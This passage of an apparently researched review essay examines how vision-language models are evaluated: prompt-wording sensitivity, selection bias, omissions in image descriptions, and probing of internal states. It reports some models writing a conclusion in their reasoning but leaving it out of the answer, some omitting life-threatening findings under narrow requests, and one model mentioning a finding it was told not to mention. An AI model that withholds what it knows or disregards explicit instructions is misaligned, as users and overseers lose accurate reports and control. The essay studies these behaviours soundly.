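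Under the usual method, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared its written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent. The average correlation between rankings under different wordings, where 1 means the same order every time, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so the ranking still varied with the wording.

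The judge can also add variation. The scores of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a standard deviation of 2 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Neither figure is large, but a judge may not behave the same way under every wording.

Extraction errors explain less in the multimodal studies. Ismithdeen and colleagues used a rule to extract the answer letters and passed unclear responses to GPT-4o-mini. They checked the results for GPT-4o on MMStar by hand and found that 99.3% of the letters had been extracted correctly. Yet GPT-4o scored 51.0% on that benchmark when told to respond only with the letter and 62.3% when only its last line had to contain the letter. An average of 99.3% could hide one prompt with many errors, so evaluators should report this figure for each prompt. But GPT-4o scored low under many of the prompts that required only a letter,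 and extraction errors are unlikely to have caused all of those low scores.

The prompts in *Promptception* often used a placeholder for the answer letter, and the smallest model, InternVL2.5-1B, sometimes copied it instead of choosing a letter. This caused some of the paper's worst results. With one prompt that warned of penalties, the model's accuracy on MVBench dropped from 60.6% to 37.0%. A judge could not have found an answer in the copied placeholders, but these responses are still poor evidence about the model's vision. An evaluator who sees a drop like this should read the responses and repair the prompt.

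The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The 12 multiple-choice wordings that Hua and colleagues used vary the option labels and the requested phrasing, but none invites the model to reason at length or tells it to be careless. These are mostly changes of form, and they had small effects under careful marking. The ten changes of form in *Promptception* also had fairly small effects. So the artifact explanation seems largely right for rewordings of the same request, but it doesn't account for the effects of prompts that change how much the model may write or what counts as a good answer.

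Individual answers can change with the wording, however, even when total scores barely move. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 300 questions, each asked in all 12 wordings. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, some answers were right and others wrong. The mathematics questions in this sample also came with different worked examples each time, so wording isn't the only cause. In *ActionLens*, swapping the red and blue boxes made little difference to most models' totals, but between 8% and 22% of individual answers changed. An evaluator should therefore ask about the theft in the Cookie Theft drawing in several ways before concluding that a model cannot recognize it.

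### Drawing a sample of wordings

A sensible procedure begins by writing down what every wording must ask for and what it must not reveal. For example, a directed question about relationships must ask how the people are connected without suggesting a particular connection. Several people, or a language model, can then write 30 or 40 candidate wordings. People who have not seen any results remove those that change the meaning, and the evaluator picks about a dozen of the rest at random before testing begins.

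*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models can write variations of a prompt but cannot judge which will be most effective, so they are not useful for choosing among the candidates. A dozen wordings seems to be enough for changes of form, at least judging by Hua and colleagues, whose results with 12 wordings of ARC-Challenge closely matched those with more than 100. If the aim is to predict how a model will serve real users, the wordings should come from real requests, in roughly the proportions in which people use them.

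The evaluator should vary the answer format separately from the wording. They might run all 12 wordings once asking for only a letter and again with room to reason. Averaging the scores from the two formats would repeat the problem with the 59 prompts on MMMU-Pro. Open descriptions have no letter to extract, but the hand-marked sample used to check the judge should still include answers to every wording.

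Three numbers then summarize the results for each request. The mean estimates what the model does under a typical wording. The standard deviation or range shows how far off a test with a single wording could have been. The best score, if the evaluator confirms it on new pictures, is evidence of what the model can do under favourable conditions. For a product that people rely on, the worst score may matter more.

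The uncertainty of the mean comes from both the wordings and the questions. If *s* is the standard deviation between wordings, *W* is the number of wordings and *e* is the standard error due to the choice of questions, then approximately

standard error of the mean = √(*s*² ÷ *W* + *e*²).

For GPT-4o under the 11 versions of the baseline request, *s* is 1.6 and *e* is about 1.2, which gives 1.3 points. Using 100 wordings would reduce this only to 1.2, while using four times as many questions with the same 11 wordings would reduce it to about 0.8. Once an evaluator has a dozen wordings, adding pictures usually helps more than adding wordings.

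The same approach works for the gap between open and directed requests. Suppose that ten open wordings give a mean of 42%, a standard deviation of 2 and a range of 39% to 45%, and ten directed wordings give a mean of 55%, a standard deviation of 4 and a range of 49% to 62%. The gap is 13 points, and the choice of wordings contributes a standard error of √(2² ÷ 10 + 4² ÷ 10), or 1.4 points. Even the lowest-scoring directed wording scores higher than the best open one, so the gap can't be explained by which wording of each kind was chosen. The evaluator can resample pictures and wordings together to include the uncertainty from the pictures.

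If the score ranges for spontaneous and directed prompts overlapped heavily, a single pair of prompts could have produced almost any gap, including a negative one. POSIX notes that developers often announce language models without analyzing prompt sensitivity, so readers usually can't tell whether a published score is typical.

### Choosing the best wording on the test itself

An evaluator who tries many wordings and keeps the highest-scoring one is selecting partly for luck. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true score of 50%, and chance moves each result by a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest result will be about 1.87 standard deviations above the true score, or 53.7%. With 61 wordings, it would be about 54.6%. These figures assume that the chance errors are independent. Wordings tested on the same questions usually share some luck, but this raises or lowers all their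 scores together, so it doesn't affect which one scores highest.

A best score can reflect a real improvement even when it was selected from several results. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-4o's highest score was 68.0%, 14.5 points above its baseline. Luck may have added a point or so, since the five prompts that allowed reasoning averaged 66.4%. But all five scored at least 64.6%, so most of the improvement must be real. InternVL3-8B's third place on BLINK depended on a single question, so it does not warrant the same confidence.

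The remedy is to choose the wording on one set of pictures and measure the model's score on another. With CogBench's 251 pictures, an evaluator could pick the best wording on 125 and measure its score on the other 126, then swap the two sets and average the results. The evaluator should also report how many wordings she tried. *ProSA* (2024), a study of prompt sensitivity in text-only models, warns that findings about prompt sensitivity could help people produce cherry-picked evaluation reports.

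The open request needs the same treatment as the directed one. In the example above, an evaluator who compared the best of 20 directed wordings with a single open wording would report a gap of nearly 4 points even if the two kinds of request worked equally well.

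## Finding out why the model left something out

Suppose a model never mentions the theft in the Cookie Theft drawing, no matter how the evaluator words the open request. It may not have detected the boy's hand in the jar. It may have detected the hand, the jar and the mother facing away, but not inferred that the children are stealing. It may have interpreted "Describe this image in detail" as a request for visible things only. Or it may have inferred the theft while producing its answer but left it out, perhaps to avoid accusing a child.

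The explanation matters because a sharper picture may help a model that missed the hand, but it won't help one that read the request too narrowly. It makes sense to test first whether the model detected the clues, then whether it drew the conclusion, and then whether it left that conclusion out of its answer, because each step depends on the one before.

### Sorting the omissions

An evaluator might start with conclusions that a model left out of its open descriptions. She first asks neutral questions about the clues behind each one, such as "What is the boy's hand doing?" CogBench's lists of observations are useful for writing these questions. If the model gets the clues right, she asks for the conclusion. If it gets that right too, she changes the open request to something like "Tell me the story in this picture", which invites interpretation without naming the missing conclusion. Finally,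 she checks whether the model's chain of thought for the original request contained the conclusion.

| What the model does | Omissions | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the clues wrong | 18 | It did not detect them |
| Gets the clues right and the conclusion wrong | 22 | It did not make the inference |
| Gets both right, and includes the conclusion when asked for the story | 41 | It took the open request to exclude such things |
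| Gets both right, and had already written the conclusion in its reasoning | 4 | It withheld the conclusion |
| Gets both right, with no further evidence | 15 | Unclear |

A further test for the 22 failed inferences is to give the model the clues in writing, without the picture. If it then infers the theft, it can reason about children and cookies but has trouble combining clues from a picture.

A correct answer to a follow-up question shows that the model can reach the conclusion when asked, but not that it had already done so while writing the description. It may have reached some of the 41 conclusions only when asked for a story.

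### Failures that remain when the evaluator asks directly

*Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (Dahou, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can say how one object in a picture differs from the rest. Its benchmark, SalBench, has 2,514 computer-made grids, in which one item differs in colour, size or orientation, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with an odd one among them. The prompt explains that one object differs and lists the possible features, so a model is very unlikely to fail because it misjudged what the evaluator wanted to know.

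GPT-4o scored 89.2 on the grids and 47.6 on the photographs. The paper's abstract calls the second figure accuracy, but both are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Telling GPT-4o which object was the odd one didn't raise its score on the photographs. It scored 47.3 when the prompt gave the object's coordinates and 42.6 when a red box marked it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with the box, from 48.2 to 53.9. So for these two models, finding the object was at most a small part of the difficulty.

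The scores on photographs are hard to interpret, though. They are averages over seven features, with rare features counting as much as common ones. Colour is one of the differences in about 84% of the photographs, so a program that always answered "colour" would have 84% precision and 100% recall on that feature, which gives an F1 score of about 91%. GPT-4o scored between 88% and 92% on colour, depending on how many objects the photograph contained. It scored much lower on size (30% to 36%) and location (5% to 28%), but people might not agree on whether an object stands out because of its location. Dahou and colleagues describe such tasks as trivial for humans, but they report no human score for comparison.

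The grids are better evidence, because each has exactly one right answer. When the odd item was much larger or smaller than the others, GPT-4o correctly named size in 93.3% of cases. With moderate differences it was right in 59.1%, and with the smallest ones in 36.8%, which is close to what a guess among three features would earn. Its accuracy on colour fell from almost 100% to 66.1% as the colours became more alike, while orientation stayed above 96%. A model that had misunderstood the request would presumably fail on large differences as well as small ones, so this pattern points to a failure to detect the difference. (Some of the smallest differences may be hard for people to see too.)

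Adding a red box around the odd item lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the largest size differences from 93.3% to 42.5%. The lower score doesn't necessarily show that GPT-4o failed to see the item's size, because the box may have made the item look different in colour.

Dahou and colleagues suspect that vision encoders lose the details. They tested five encoders by comparing each one's summary of a picture, a single list of numbers, with its summaries of sentences such as "One object is different in size compared to the others". The right sentence was the closest match for 41% to 55% of the grids, compared with about 25% for random choice. For the photographs, the figure was no more than 12%, below the 14.6% they give for random choice. This is fairly indirect evidence about multimodal models, because the language model usually receives numbers for every patch of the picture, and these may preserve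 a difference that the summary loses.

They also trained four small models on about two million examples made from grids of icons, but the models scored only 16% to 19% on the benchmark's grids. A model that gave the same answer for every grid would score about 17%, so the four models seem to have learned almost nothing about the task. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model of similar size, scored 55.7% without this extra training, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 88.8%. A fault in this training run therefore seems more likely than the researchers' conclusion that current designs and training methods are unsuitable for this kind of perception.

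Low resolution is a more ordinary reason for a model to miss a detail. *InCue* (2026), which steers a model's attention towards the relevant part of a picture, could not help when the target was extremely small, because the numbers representing the picture no longer contained the detail. This happened mainly when a model represented the whole picture with as few as 576 tokens. In other failures, the models seemed to rely on what is usual, such as red fire hydrants and white tablecloths.

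Enlarging part of the picture can help separate these two causes. If the model reports the tilted stool correctly from an enlarged crop but not from the whole drawing, the original resolution was probably too low. If the crop makes no difference, an expectation may be overriding the picture. This may have happened with Guo and colleagues' photographs of aeroplanes without engines, since tools for cropping and enhancing the photographs barely improved the models' answers.

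### From the clues to the conclusion

GPT-4o's open descriptions contained only 11.2% of CogBench's next events, but it may still be able to work out what will happen next. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tests a related ability with 200 questions, each showing a picture and two captions, one placing the picture before some event and the other after it. GPT-4o chose the correct caption 95% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 did so 97% of the time.

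As with CogBench's multiple-choice questions, choosing the right option doesn't show that GPT-4o could have named the event without the options. But the result makes a general inability to place a scene in time an unlikely explanation. That explanation is still plausible for the older open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, which scored 72.5%, or 45% after correcting for guesses between two options.

A model can also fail because it doesn't put two clues together. If a shopping page gives one brand in its title and another in its specifications, and the model describes the page as consistent, it may have misread one of the brands or read both correctly without comparing them. Asking it to copy out each brand separately would show which happened. An evaluator can likewise ask about the boy's hand and the mother's gaze separately.

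### What people leave out of captions

People usually write image captions for a purpose, and some of the best-known captions were written under rules about what to leave out. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) describes a collection of more than a million captions of everyday photographs, written by workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers were asked to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. Their instructions included "Do not describe things that might have happened in the future or past", and also ruled out proper names and anything a person in the picture might say.

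A worker who followed these rules would not mention that the boy in the Cookie Theft drawing is about to fall. But the rules allow the worker to call the woman a mother or say that the children are stealing. So the rules could help explain why models seldom mention next events, but not why GPT-4o named only 29.3% of the relationships in CogBench when given an open request.

Cafagna, van Deemter and Gatt (2023), in *HL Dataset*, took 14,997 of the COCO photographs, each showing at least one person, and asked workers where the picture was taken, what the person was doing and why. The instructions encouraged personal interpretation, and three people answered each question for every picture. A COCO worker had captioned one photograph as a woman and a boy sitting in the snow outside a cabin. The new answers for it mentioned a ski resort, a rest after skiing and a wish to have a good time together.

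Lack of space can't explain why the COCO captions left such things out. The new answers averaged 6 words, about half as long as the COCO captions of the same pictures. Other people rated how likely each answer was, given the picture. The average rating was 4.47 out of 5, with slightly lower ratings for reasons than for places and actions. These ratings show that the interpretations were widely shared, but not that they were true, because nobody asked the people in the photographs why they were there.

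The two collections used different workers as well as different questions. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* describes a more controlled experiment, in which people captioned the same 100 COCO photographs under one of four sets of instructions. With COCO's instructions, 2% of the captions mentioned what came before or after the scene, compared with 44% under new instructions to include this. The other two sets came from the training data of two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, and were written to elicit details such as the number and position of objects. With these, 0% and 1% of the captions mentioned what came before or after the scene, so COCO's rules alone don't explain the omission.

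Asking for longer captions didn't solve the problem either. The longer captions had more of what people already tended to mention, such as counts and positions, but not the kinds of information they usually left out.

### How far the captions explain today's models

The best direct evidence that training captions affect what a model mentions without being asked comes from older, smaller models. Cafagna and colleagues combined the answers about place, action and reason into short narratives and fine-tuned three captioning models on them. Before this training, one of them, GIT, captioned a photograph as two girls looking at their phones. Afterwards it wrote that they were reading a text message on the street while waiting for their friend. It had learned to give reasons instead of describing only what was visible. That isn't always an improvement, since a model trained to give a reason for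 everything may invent one when the picture doesn't suggest any.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* tests how well models answer explicit questions, not what they mention without being asked. It estimates that fewer than 1% of the captions and other texts used to train LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo describe what happens before or after a scene, and it links such gaps to low scores on questions about time, counting, position and absence. In the clearest causal test, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 54.4% on counting after extra training in which 39% of the examples involved counting, and 50.7% after the same amount of training with few such examples.

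The paper warns that it is difficult to draw conclusions about GPT-4o and other models whose training data are secret. Developers also train their models on conversations and on people's ratings of answers, which could strengthen or weaken a habit learned from captions. Language models now write many training captions as well. The training data for LLaVA-1.5 include text written by GPT-4, and the same kinds of information are scarce there too. So it is reasonable to suspect caption habits when a 2026 model leaves out the theft, but none of these studies traces an omission by a current model to its training captions.

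### When the request is about something else

A model can also leave something out because the request directs it to a narrow task. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, compares this with inattentional blindness, in which people focused on one thing fail to notice another in plain view. In the best-known experiment, about half of the people counting basketball passes didn't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the scene.

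For a model *m* and an item *i*, let *R*(open) be 1 if the model reports the extra object under an open request and 0 if it doesn't. *R*(task) records the same thing when the model has a narrow task to do. The inattentional gap for that item is

*IG* = *R*(open) − *R*(task).

The model's overall gap is the average over items with *R*(open) = 1. This excludes objects the model couldn't report even under the open request, so a failure to see them doesn't count as an effect of the task. But it also means each remaining item has a gap of 0 or 1, never −1. If a model mentioned an object 80% of the time under either request, purely by chance, the average would still be 20%. McNemar's test, which Shin also reports, avoids this problem by counting changes in both directions.

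For the main experiment with pictures, Shin collected 12 chest images from the web and added a yellow star or a faint disc on the left or right side, making 48 pictures. One request told the model to count the pairs of ribs carefully. The other told it to "describe everything you see, including anything unexpected or artificial". These are the results for the star, with false alarms from 11 of the images without any added object:

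| Model | Reported the star while counting ribs | Reported the star under the open request | False alarms under the open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 96% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 79% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 79% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 88% | 18% |

In 21 pictures, GPT-4o reported the star under the open request but not while counting ribs. The reverse never happened, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. GPT-4o evidently could detect the star, but when asked to count ribs, it gave a number without mentioning the star.

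The open request comes close to asking about the star, however, because an object pasted onto an X-ray is both unexpected and artificial. This makes the request more like a directed prompt than "Describe this image in detail" would be, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would mention the star to a user who only wanted a description. The wording may also have encouraged GPT-4o's false alarms, since it reported an artificial object in 4 of the 11 images that had none. Even so, its hit rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by enough to give a *d*′ of 1.38.

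The image set is very small, with only 10 different scenes, because two of the 12 images are duplicates. One scene is an anatomical drawing and another is a photograph of old X-ray equipment. Shin disclosed this and repeated the analysis with the eight actual X-ray scenes. GPT-4o still reported the star in none of the pictures while counting and in 94% under the open request, so the odd images don't explain the result. But a yellow star isn't a medical finding, and a request to count ribs arguably called for leaving it out. The models had also been told that the images were synthetic research material, which may have made them less likely to mention the star.

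A model that doesn't mention the star may still have processed it. In many open models, the picture comes before the request, and each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model therefore represents the picture the same way whether it is asked to count ribs or to describe everything, and the request affects only how the model uses that representation afterwards. Shin likewise attributes the effect to reporting, not to a limit on perception like the one in people. Tests of the model's internal states could show whether it had registered the star in any useful sense when asked to count.

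### Omissions that could cost a life

Shin's experiments used written scenarios instead of images, which rules out poor vision as the reason for an omission. Each of 64 short descriptions of a scan mentioned a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening problem, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lung and heart). When asked for all clinically significant findings, four models reported the second problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported the second problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

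The judge models read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they may have missed some later warnings. When Shin ran the nodule request again three weeks later and had the judges read the full answers, the two OpenAI models reported the second problem in 19% to 20% of cases, about twice the original rate but still very low. Under a stricter instruction to mention only the nodule, all four models left out the second problem every time. In that test they were following an explicit prohibition, which is different from leaving something out of a work-up that didn't prohibit it.

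Short answers explain part of the pattern. In another experiment, answers to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and hardly ever mentioned the second problem. With three questions, answers averaged 1,046 characters, and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the second problem in 88% of cases. The OpenAI models never mentioned it, however many questions they were asked.

Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, reporting the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of the cases with a narrow request. It still reported the finding in 96% of cases when the instruction forbade any mention of it and warned that mentioning it would count as a failure. GPT-5 never reported the finding under a narrow request in its valid answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in at most 9% of cases. Shin suggests that developers give different weights to following instructions and reporting dangers during training, which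 is plausible but untested. These results come from 24 written scenarios, and Opus 4.8 was not tested in the experiment with the star, so it may not report unrequested findings in pictures as often.

As a remedy, Shin added a second model to review the reports. GPT-4o-mini wrote a report on the nodule, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the report and the original description and was asked to flag any missing critical finding. GPT-4o-mini omitted the finding in all 24 scenarios, and Claude caught every omission. In 24 similar scenarios with no second problem, Claude raised three false alerts, none of which included an invented acute finding.

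Three false alerts in 24 cases is a rate of 12.5%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 32%. In practice, the burden of false alerts depends on how rare the dangerous findings are. If 1 scan in 100 had one, then 1,000 scans would produce at most 10 correct alerts and, at a rate of 12.5%, about 124 false ones. That may be acceptable if a doctor can dismiss each alert in a few seconds. The reviewer also had the finding in writing, so someone would have to test separately whether the remedy works when the finding is a faint shadow on an X-ray.

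The second reviewer is a useful safeguard, but because it is a different model given a different request, it reveals little about why the first model left the finding out. To diagnose the omission, the evaluator should give the open request to the same model, as Shin did in the main experiments.

### Instructions with a hidden flaw

Models sometimes fail to mention that a user's request makes no sense. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test called RUMS from 654 pictures, each with an instruction that the model can't or shouldn't simply carry out. One picture shows a desk with several computers, and the instruction is "Turn off the computer and store it away." In another example, the user asks for steps to move a sofa through a doorway that is clearly too narrow.

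In the unasked condition, the model got only the picture and the instruction, and a judge model decided whether its answer pointed out the flaw or dealt with it properly. In the asked condition, the model answered a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the referenced entity in the task actually present in the scene?" OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that reasons before it answers, flagged 31.49% of the flaws without being asked and answered 83.48% of the direct questions correctly.

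Since every instruction in the collection is flawed, each kind of flaw has only one right answer to its direct question. The right answers in this table follow from the wording of those questions:

| Hidden flaw | Tasks | Right answer | o3 unasked | o3 asked | GPT-4o unasked | GPT-4o asked | Qwen2.5-VL-7B asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object is missing | 142 | No | 28.2% | 96.5% | 44.4% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
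| Reference is ambiguous | 82 | Yes | 37.8% | 97.6% | 37.0% | 95.1% | 18.3% |
| Facts contradict each other | 272 | Yes | 25.4% | 75.4% | 32.4% | 28.7% | 3.3% |
| Task is impossible or unsafe | 158 | No | 41.8% | 78.5% | 31.6% | 89.8% | 75.9% |
| All | 654 | | 31.5% | 83.5% | 35.4% | 65.1% | 43.0% |

Always answering "no" would get 142 + 158 = 300 questions right (45.9%), and always answering "yes" would get the other 354 right (54.1%). (The paper gives 354 "no" answers and 300 "yes" answers, which seems to be the wrong way round.) Three of the four open models scored below 47% when asked, so their scores are not evidence of a hidden skill. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on the two kinds of flaw where "no" is right and badly on the two where "yes" is right, as expected from a model that favours "no". Phi-3.5-Vision did best of the four with 61.2%, only 7 points better than always answering "yes".

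Yan and colleagues cite the high scores on direct questions, including Phi-3.5-Vision's, as a sign that the models have the skills but fail to use them unprompted. The evidence is stronger for o3, which scored at least 75% on all four kinds of flaw. A preference for either "yes" or "no" can't explain that result. Its totals also imply that on at least 340 tasks, o3 answered the direct question correctly but didn't flag the flaw unasked.

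Even o3's result needs a check that the paper doesn't report. A model could answer all 654 questions correctly without looking at the pictures, by assuming that anyone who asks whether the object is "actually present" suspects it isn't. To rule this out, an evaluator would ask the same questions about tasks with no flaw, such as moving the sofa through a wide doorway.

Asking GPT-4o directly helped a great deal with missing objects, ambiguous references and impossible tasks, but not with contradictions. It pointed out 32.4% of the contradictions without being asked, and answered "yes" to only 28.7% of the direct questions about them. So a failure on a direct question isn't conclusive either. The reason may be that a general question about inconsistencies covers the whole page, while an instruction to find the brand leads the model to the two fields that disagree.

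### Conclusions that the model wrote down but left out of its answer

To look for withheld conclusions, Yan and colleagues told the models to think step by step and to put their reasoning and final answer in separately labelled parts of the response. The judge assessed each part separately. GPT-4o's reasoning identified 40.9% of the flaws but its answers only 17.7%, while the figures for o3 were 28.0% and 13.5%. The open models showed almost no difference, because their reasoning rarely mentioned the flaws either.

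Yan and colleagues interpret this as suppression, and suspect that it is caused by training models to comply with users. The reasoning is good evidence that GPT-4o had detected these flaws before it answered, which no follow-up question could establish, but it is less clear whether GPT-4o suppressed them. About two thirds of its gap, and all of o3's, came from contradictions. Someone who asks for the brand of a lipstick can read in the reasoning that the page gives two brands, and then read one of them in the final answer. The conflict isn't hidden from that person, although software that extracts only the final answer would lose it.

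GPT-4o's ordinary replies, which had no separate reasoning and answer parts, support this interpretation. They pointed out 32.4% of the contradictions, compared with 7.0% for the marked answers. The format with separate parts seems to have moved many of the warnings from the answer into the reasoning. In one printed example, GPT-4o mentions several laptops in its reasoning and says to shut down each of them in its answer. Yan and colleagues present this as a failure to raise the ambiguity, but their marking rules accept an answer that covers every possible object.

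A conclusion that appears in the model's hidden reasoning but nowhere in what the user sees would be stronger evidence of withholding. An evaluator could also repeat the test and tell the model that its answer should include anything the user would want to know. If GPT-4o then mentioned the two brands in its answer, the omission would have come from the format.

Written reasoning can also leave out things that affected the answer. In *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to name the colour of a polygon in pictures with marks that suggested a wrong colour. In 50 scenes that the model got right without the marks, it chose the suggested colour 44 times when they were present, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention them. Adding a misleading written hint made the explanations more likely to mention the misleading suggestions,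 but made the answers slightly worse. The model chose the wrong colour 49 times, and only 6 explanations mentioned neither the marks nor the hint.

Most of the 49 explanations mentioned only the written hint. Rahimiakbar and colleagues point out that without a separate question about the marks, nobody can tell whether the model failed to perceive them or just didn't report them. The same limit applies to the Cookie Theft drawing. If the theft appears in the chain of thought, the model had reached that conclusion before answering, but it may also have done so without writing it there, and an evaluator would need evidence from inside the model to find out.

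### Making the model ask

Yan and colleagues also tested two ways to get models to mention flaws. A system message asking for caution, and for correctness over compliance, raised the share of flaws flagged by about 15 percentage points for both o3 and GPT-4o. Allowing the models to ask a clarifying question instead of answering helped GPT-4o much more than o3. GPT-4o asked one in 52% of cases, and its overall score rose from 35.4% to 58.2%. Almost all of o3's questions were relevant to the hidden flaw, but it asked one in only 14% of cases, so its score barely changed.

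When the prompt required a clarifying question, o3's questions addressed the flaw in 94.6% of cases and GPT-4o's in 96.3%. This is further evidence that both models could find most of the flaws. But the requirement also implies that something about the task is unclear, and in these pictures the flaw is usually the obvious thing to ask about. It therefore makes a model look for a problem even if it would otherwise have accepted the instruction.

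The paper reports no test of forced clarification on flawless tasks. On such tasks, every question would delay a user whose instruction was already good, and some would raise problems that don't exist. Pairing each flawed task with a corrected version would show how often the questions are unnecessary. If questions about whether the sofa would fit appeared in 95% of responses to pictures with a narrow doorway and 10% of responses to those with a wide one, they would reflect the doorway's width. If they were just as common with the wide doorway, they would reflect only a general association between moving sofas and narrow doorways.

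## Looking for unreported information inside the model

In the RUMS test, some of the flaws that GPT-4o left out of its answers appeared in its written reasoning. A model may also extract information from a picture without writing it down anywhere. If the model is open, an evaluator can look for this information in the numbers the network calculates while producing its answer.

The language model inside a multimodal model works in layers, often about 30. After each layer, every token of the picture and the prompt has a list of several thousand numbers, called its internal state. The next layer updates each token's state using the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the state of the final token determines how likely each possible next token is.

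### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on internal states. To look for theft, an evaluator could give a model 1,000 pictures of children stealing something and 1,000 similar pictures without a theft, all with the request "Describe this image in detail". She would record the state of the prompt's last token after, say, layer 15. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results:

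score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*.

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the state. Training sets the weights and the constant *b* so that the score is positive for thefts and negative for the other pictures. The evaluator then has to test the probe on new pictures, because a probe with several thousand weights could separate a few hundred training pictures perfectly even if their labels were random.

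If the probe classifies 90% of the new pictures correctly, the state differs in some way between the two kinds of picture. The difference may only be the presence of a jar, if jars are more common in the theft pictures. The inference may also happen in the probe itself, since it learned in training which combinations of hands, jars and distracted mothers count as theft. Even if the state represents the theft, later layers may not use that information.

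Hong and Quan's experiment with black rectangles shows that a successful probe may reveal little about a model's behaviour. They trained probes to distinguish the black pictures from real ones, and in all nine models the best layer gave an accuracy of at least 99%. Yet Qwen3-VL-32B invented an answer for 1.1% of the black pictures and Molmo2-4B for 99.4%. A black rectangle probably changes so many of the model's internal values that a classifier can easily detect it. Hong and Quan conclude only that the internal states reflect the picture's absence, not that this influences the answer.

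They also measured how much more likely sentences such as "The image is completely black" became when the picture was black. For Molmo2-4B, the increase was small in 42.8% of cases. They classify these cases as encoder failures, in which the encoder makes black and real pictures indistinguishable. But their probes distinguished the two almost perfectly from the model's first layer on, so the failure must come later.

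Earlier versions of the paper reported that in 75.9% of cases a model registered that the picture was missing, depended on the picture and still invented an answer. The corrected figure is 28.1%. The original test compared the likelihood of the model's own response with that of a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own response is nearly always more likely, even when it is itself a refusal, so reading the responses would have revealed the mistake.

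### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers change one of the model's internal states during the computation and check whether the answer changes. In activation patching, they copy a state from a run with one picture into a run with another.

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, compared a model's answers with the output of probes on its layers. They used 197 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary ostrich and one with a third leg edited in, and asked how many legs the animal had. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones. But in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number for an edited picture, a probe on at least one middle layer gave the true number a probability above 50%.

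They then copied the state of the prompt's last token from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary one, at a single layer each time. This raised the score for the edited number, relative to the familiar one, by an average of only 0.067 just before layer 27, 0.223 just after it, and 0.301 at the end of the network.

Copying the last token's state at the very end simply reproduces the output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the whole effect of the edit. These scores are logarithmic, which means that the third leg multiplied the odds of "3" against "2" by only about 1.35. The state before layer 27 carried less than a quarter of even this small effect. So the number of legs was often readable in the middle layers, but the states that contained it had little influence on the answer. (The other tokens still represented the ordinary ostrich, and later layers could bring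 that information back in.)

A patch can also fail because there was no unreported information to find. Zhang (2026, *Encoded but Disconnected*) studied wrong answers to POPE's yes-or-no questions in three open models, applying each model's final step to its middle layers to see which token it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 68% to 91% of the errors, the right answer ranked first in at least one middle layer. Copying in internal states from questions with the opposite answer changed none of 50 answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, none of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B.

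Zhang concludes that the middle layers encode the right answer but that this information does not affect the output. His figures suggest a simpler explanation, that these layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers favoured "yes" in at least 95% of cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", they favoured "no" in fewer than 5%. Examining the same layers on questions that the models correctly answered with "no" would test this explanation.

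Each of Zhang's patches also replaced the state of only one token. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that patching the whole sequence in nine models gave very different results. Replacing the states of the picture's tokens accounted for most of the effect, while replacing those of the text tokens changed at most 2% of the answers. Finding no effect from patching one token is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores the information.

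### Prompts that differ only in the closing instruction

In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) used interventions to test whether the wording of a prompt changes how information about a picture affects the answer. They asked ten open models which quadrant of a picture contained an object, such as a dog, with the four quadrants as options A to D. Only the closing instruction changed. It was "Answer with only the letter (A–D)" in one version, "Let's think step by step" in another, and in a third, an instruction to "describe where you see the object mentioned above" and then answer with only the letter.

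Because the word "dog" comes after the picture, its state can contain information about where the dog is. For each layer, Wang and Xu averaged the states of the object's name over all the questions with the object in the top left, and did the same for the other quadrants. They then changed the state in a new question, a method called direction patching:

*h*(*p*, *ℓ*) ← *h*(*p*, *ℓ*) + *α* × [*C*(target, *ℓ*) − *C*(source, *ℓ*)].

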